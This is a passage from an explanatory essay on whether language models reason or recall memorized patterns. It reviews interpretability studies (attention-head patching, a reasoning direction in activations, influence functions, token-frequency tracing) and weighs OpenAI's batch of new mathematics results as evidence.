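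People chose correctly 71% of the time. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers were most like theirs, scored 61%, and its results across question types correlated with theirs at 0.89. Details that shouldn't matter strongly affected people's answers. When coffee was on the table, 79% of participants answered correctly, but when stew was on the table, fewer than 1% did. A second group of 70 people saw some questions twice. Those who got a question wrong the first time had 3.8 times the odds of getting it wrong again, so carelessness doesn't explain all the errors.

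To study the models' internal computation, Studdiford and Lupyan made six altered versions of each scenario. Three changed a relation that affects the answer, such as "north" to "south", and three changed a detail that doesn't, such as "painting" to "mountain". They then copied the activations of one attention head at a time from an altered version into the original. They classed the heads that changed the answer most as abstraction-sensitive when the altered version changed a relation, and as content-sensitive when it changed a detail.

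Switching off Gemma's content-sensitive attention heads made its answers much less like people's, while switching off its abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off random ones. Results were similar across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that pattern matching produces the human-like answers, and that people probably rely on it too.

This conclusion follows partly from the choice of measure. People's answers varied with irrelevant details, so removing the heads that respond to such details would make a model less like them. Removing those heads also lowered accuracy more. This is better evidence, but its statistical support is weaker. Some of the human errors may not be failures of reasoning. If almost everybody thinks the stew gets warmer, they may be assuming Ali turned on the stove to heat it.

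The explanation is also weakest for the best models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and both were less like people because they avoided common human mistakes. The researchers suspect that these models have learned better patterns, but they didn't examine either model's internal computation, and better abstract reasoning would fit the scores equally well.

### A direction for reasoning

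If models switch between reasoning and recall, the switch might be visible in their activations. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for it in four families of open models. They took the activation h at the last token of each question, averaged it over questions that call for reasoning and over questions that call for memory, and subtracted:

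r = mean of h (reasoning questions) − mean of h (memory questions)

In all four model families, the position of an activation along the direction r separated reasoning questions from memory questions. GPT-4o had also rated how much reasoning each exam question required. In Llama 3 8B, those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with position along r, and programming tasks, which require both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle. Adding r to the activations on reasoning questions and subtracting it on memory questions improved accuracy on both.

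However, the researchers measured r before the model began to answer, so r may represent the type of question rather than how the model will solve it. A model that recognized a mathematics problem and recalled its answer from training could still score high on r. The improved accuracy shows that changing activations along r affects the answer, but the researchers chose whether to add or subtract r according to the type of question.

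*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested a similar direction in Qwen3 0.6B on 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. The direction classified 99.75% correctly, but a classifier given only which words each one contained got 96%, so vocabulary could explain most of the result.

Nabi also compared the model with a version that had undergone reinforcement learning. A new direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but its average cosine similarity to the old one was only 0.453, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the old and new directions were still related. But they differed enough that researchers can't assume a direction found before training still works afterwards. Nabi didn't change any activations and makes no claim about what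 the direction does.

### Tracing answers to training data

Another approach is to look for the training documents that made an answer more likely. Removing a document and retraining the model would measure this directly, but that is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result:

influence of document z on answer q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's prediction error. The gradients ∇L(q) and ∇L(z) describe how training on the answer q and on the document z would change the model's weights. If they point the same way, the document made the answer more likely. H⁻¹ adjusts for the error's curvature in different directions.

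In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked five million training documents by their influence on the answers that two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, gave to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For factual questions, the top 500 documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions they almost never did, even when the answer was elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line often influenced answers to other slope questions, and many of the top documents explained the method in formulas or code.

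The study is good evidence that the models don't retrieve whole solutions from a few documents. It leaves open whether they apply a general procedure or imitate many similar examples. Common arithmetic facts are also hard to trace this way. One question was (7 − 4) × 7, and so many documents contain 3 × 7 = 21 that none would stand out, even if the model had memorized that fact.

There is also some doubt about what influence scores measure. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, so they knew which data had taught it. The sentences that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern. Ruis and colleagues had checked their method by removing influential documents from a fine-tuning set, which lowered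 accuracy more than removing random ones, but they had no such check for the much larger pretraining data.

In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced individual words in the reasoning of OLMo 2, a model with public training data. For each token, they compared the model's 20 most likely choices with how often each one appeared alongside the surrounding words in the training data. In one case, the model miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training data, and the model's preferences closely followed such frequencies.

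Up to 67% of wrong tokens were linked most strongly to the words just before them, rather than to the question or earlier parts of the answer. One of these three links is always the strongest, even when all three are weak, so this doesn't mean that memorization caused two-thirds of the errors.

Researchers have also traced where models learned to write "wait" before rechecking a step. DeepSeek's researchers had presented such moments as something their model discovered during reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) published its model's training data and intermediate versions, and *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used them to find when the model began using the word. "Wait" was almost absent after the first stage of training and became about 100 times more common in the second, when the data included written reasoning.

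Kou and colleagues also examined 18 models that did not have the habit before reinforcement learning. In 17 of them, "wait" remained nearly absent afterward, although accuracy across the 18 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. This supports Kambhampati's warning against treating such words as signs of insight, but the words can still be informative. When the researchers inserted arithmetic errors into Olmo 3's working, its use of "wait" and similar words distinguished errors from correct steps better after reinforcement learning than before, though it also produced more false alarms.

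### New mathematics as evidence

The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had worked on it for decades, so OpenAI's model is very unlikely to have found a complete solution in its training data. Kambhampati argued in 2024 that models need outside software to check their guesses, partly because they were bad at checking their own plans. A proof produced without the proof checker Lean counts against the strongest version of that claim. The later idea that training builds the checker's signal into the model is consistent with the result, but it could also be consistent with almost any success in a field where answers can be checked, so it is hard to refute.

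Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that OpenAI posted the manuscripts in October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with machine-checkable proof code.

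Retrieving stored solutions can't explain new proofs, but recombining known methods might. Mathematicians have published far more methods than any one person can learn, and some open problems may need only a combination that nobody has tried. Solving about 9% of the problems would fit this explanation, but it would also fit a model that reasons well and, like mathematicians, still can't solve most open problems.

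Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing every use of some method from a model's training data, then giving the model problems that require the method. If the model invented the method, recombining published methods could not explain its success. Sindlinger and colleagues did something similar with facts and grammar in small models. Removing a mathematical method would be harder, because later work that builds on it would still contain traces of it.

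An easier test would be to change one condition in a theorem so that it becomes false but still looks familiar. A model that assembles text resembling a proof would tend to "prove" the false version, while one that checks each step should find the step that fails. The roughly 3,600 problems without a posted result could also help distinguish the two. If the model usually recognized that it had no proof, it was checking its own work. If it wrote equally confident proofs for all of them, then whoever or whatever sorted the good proofs from the bad did an important part of the reasoning.

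Most people would fail the first test, including many excellent mathematicians who spend their careers combining methods that others invented. People would do better on the second, but not perfectly. Journals sometimes publish false proofs, and Studdiford and Lupyan's participants often missed small changes that reversed an answer. Some defended their wrong answers.

Kambhampati acknowledges that it is hard to tell memory from problem-solving in people too. His example is the job interview question "Why are manhole covers round?", which may once have tested analytical skill but now mostly tests whether the candidate has practised interview questions. An interviewer can ask something new and then change a detail to see whether the candidate adapts. Researchers could test models and mathematicians this way, using the same problems and standard. If a standard would also disqualify most mathematicians,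 a model's failure to meet it is a poor reason to deny that the model reasons.
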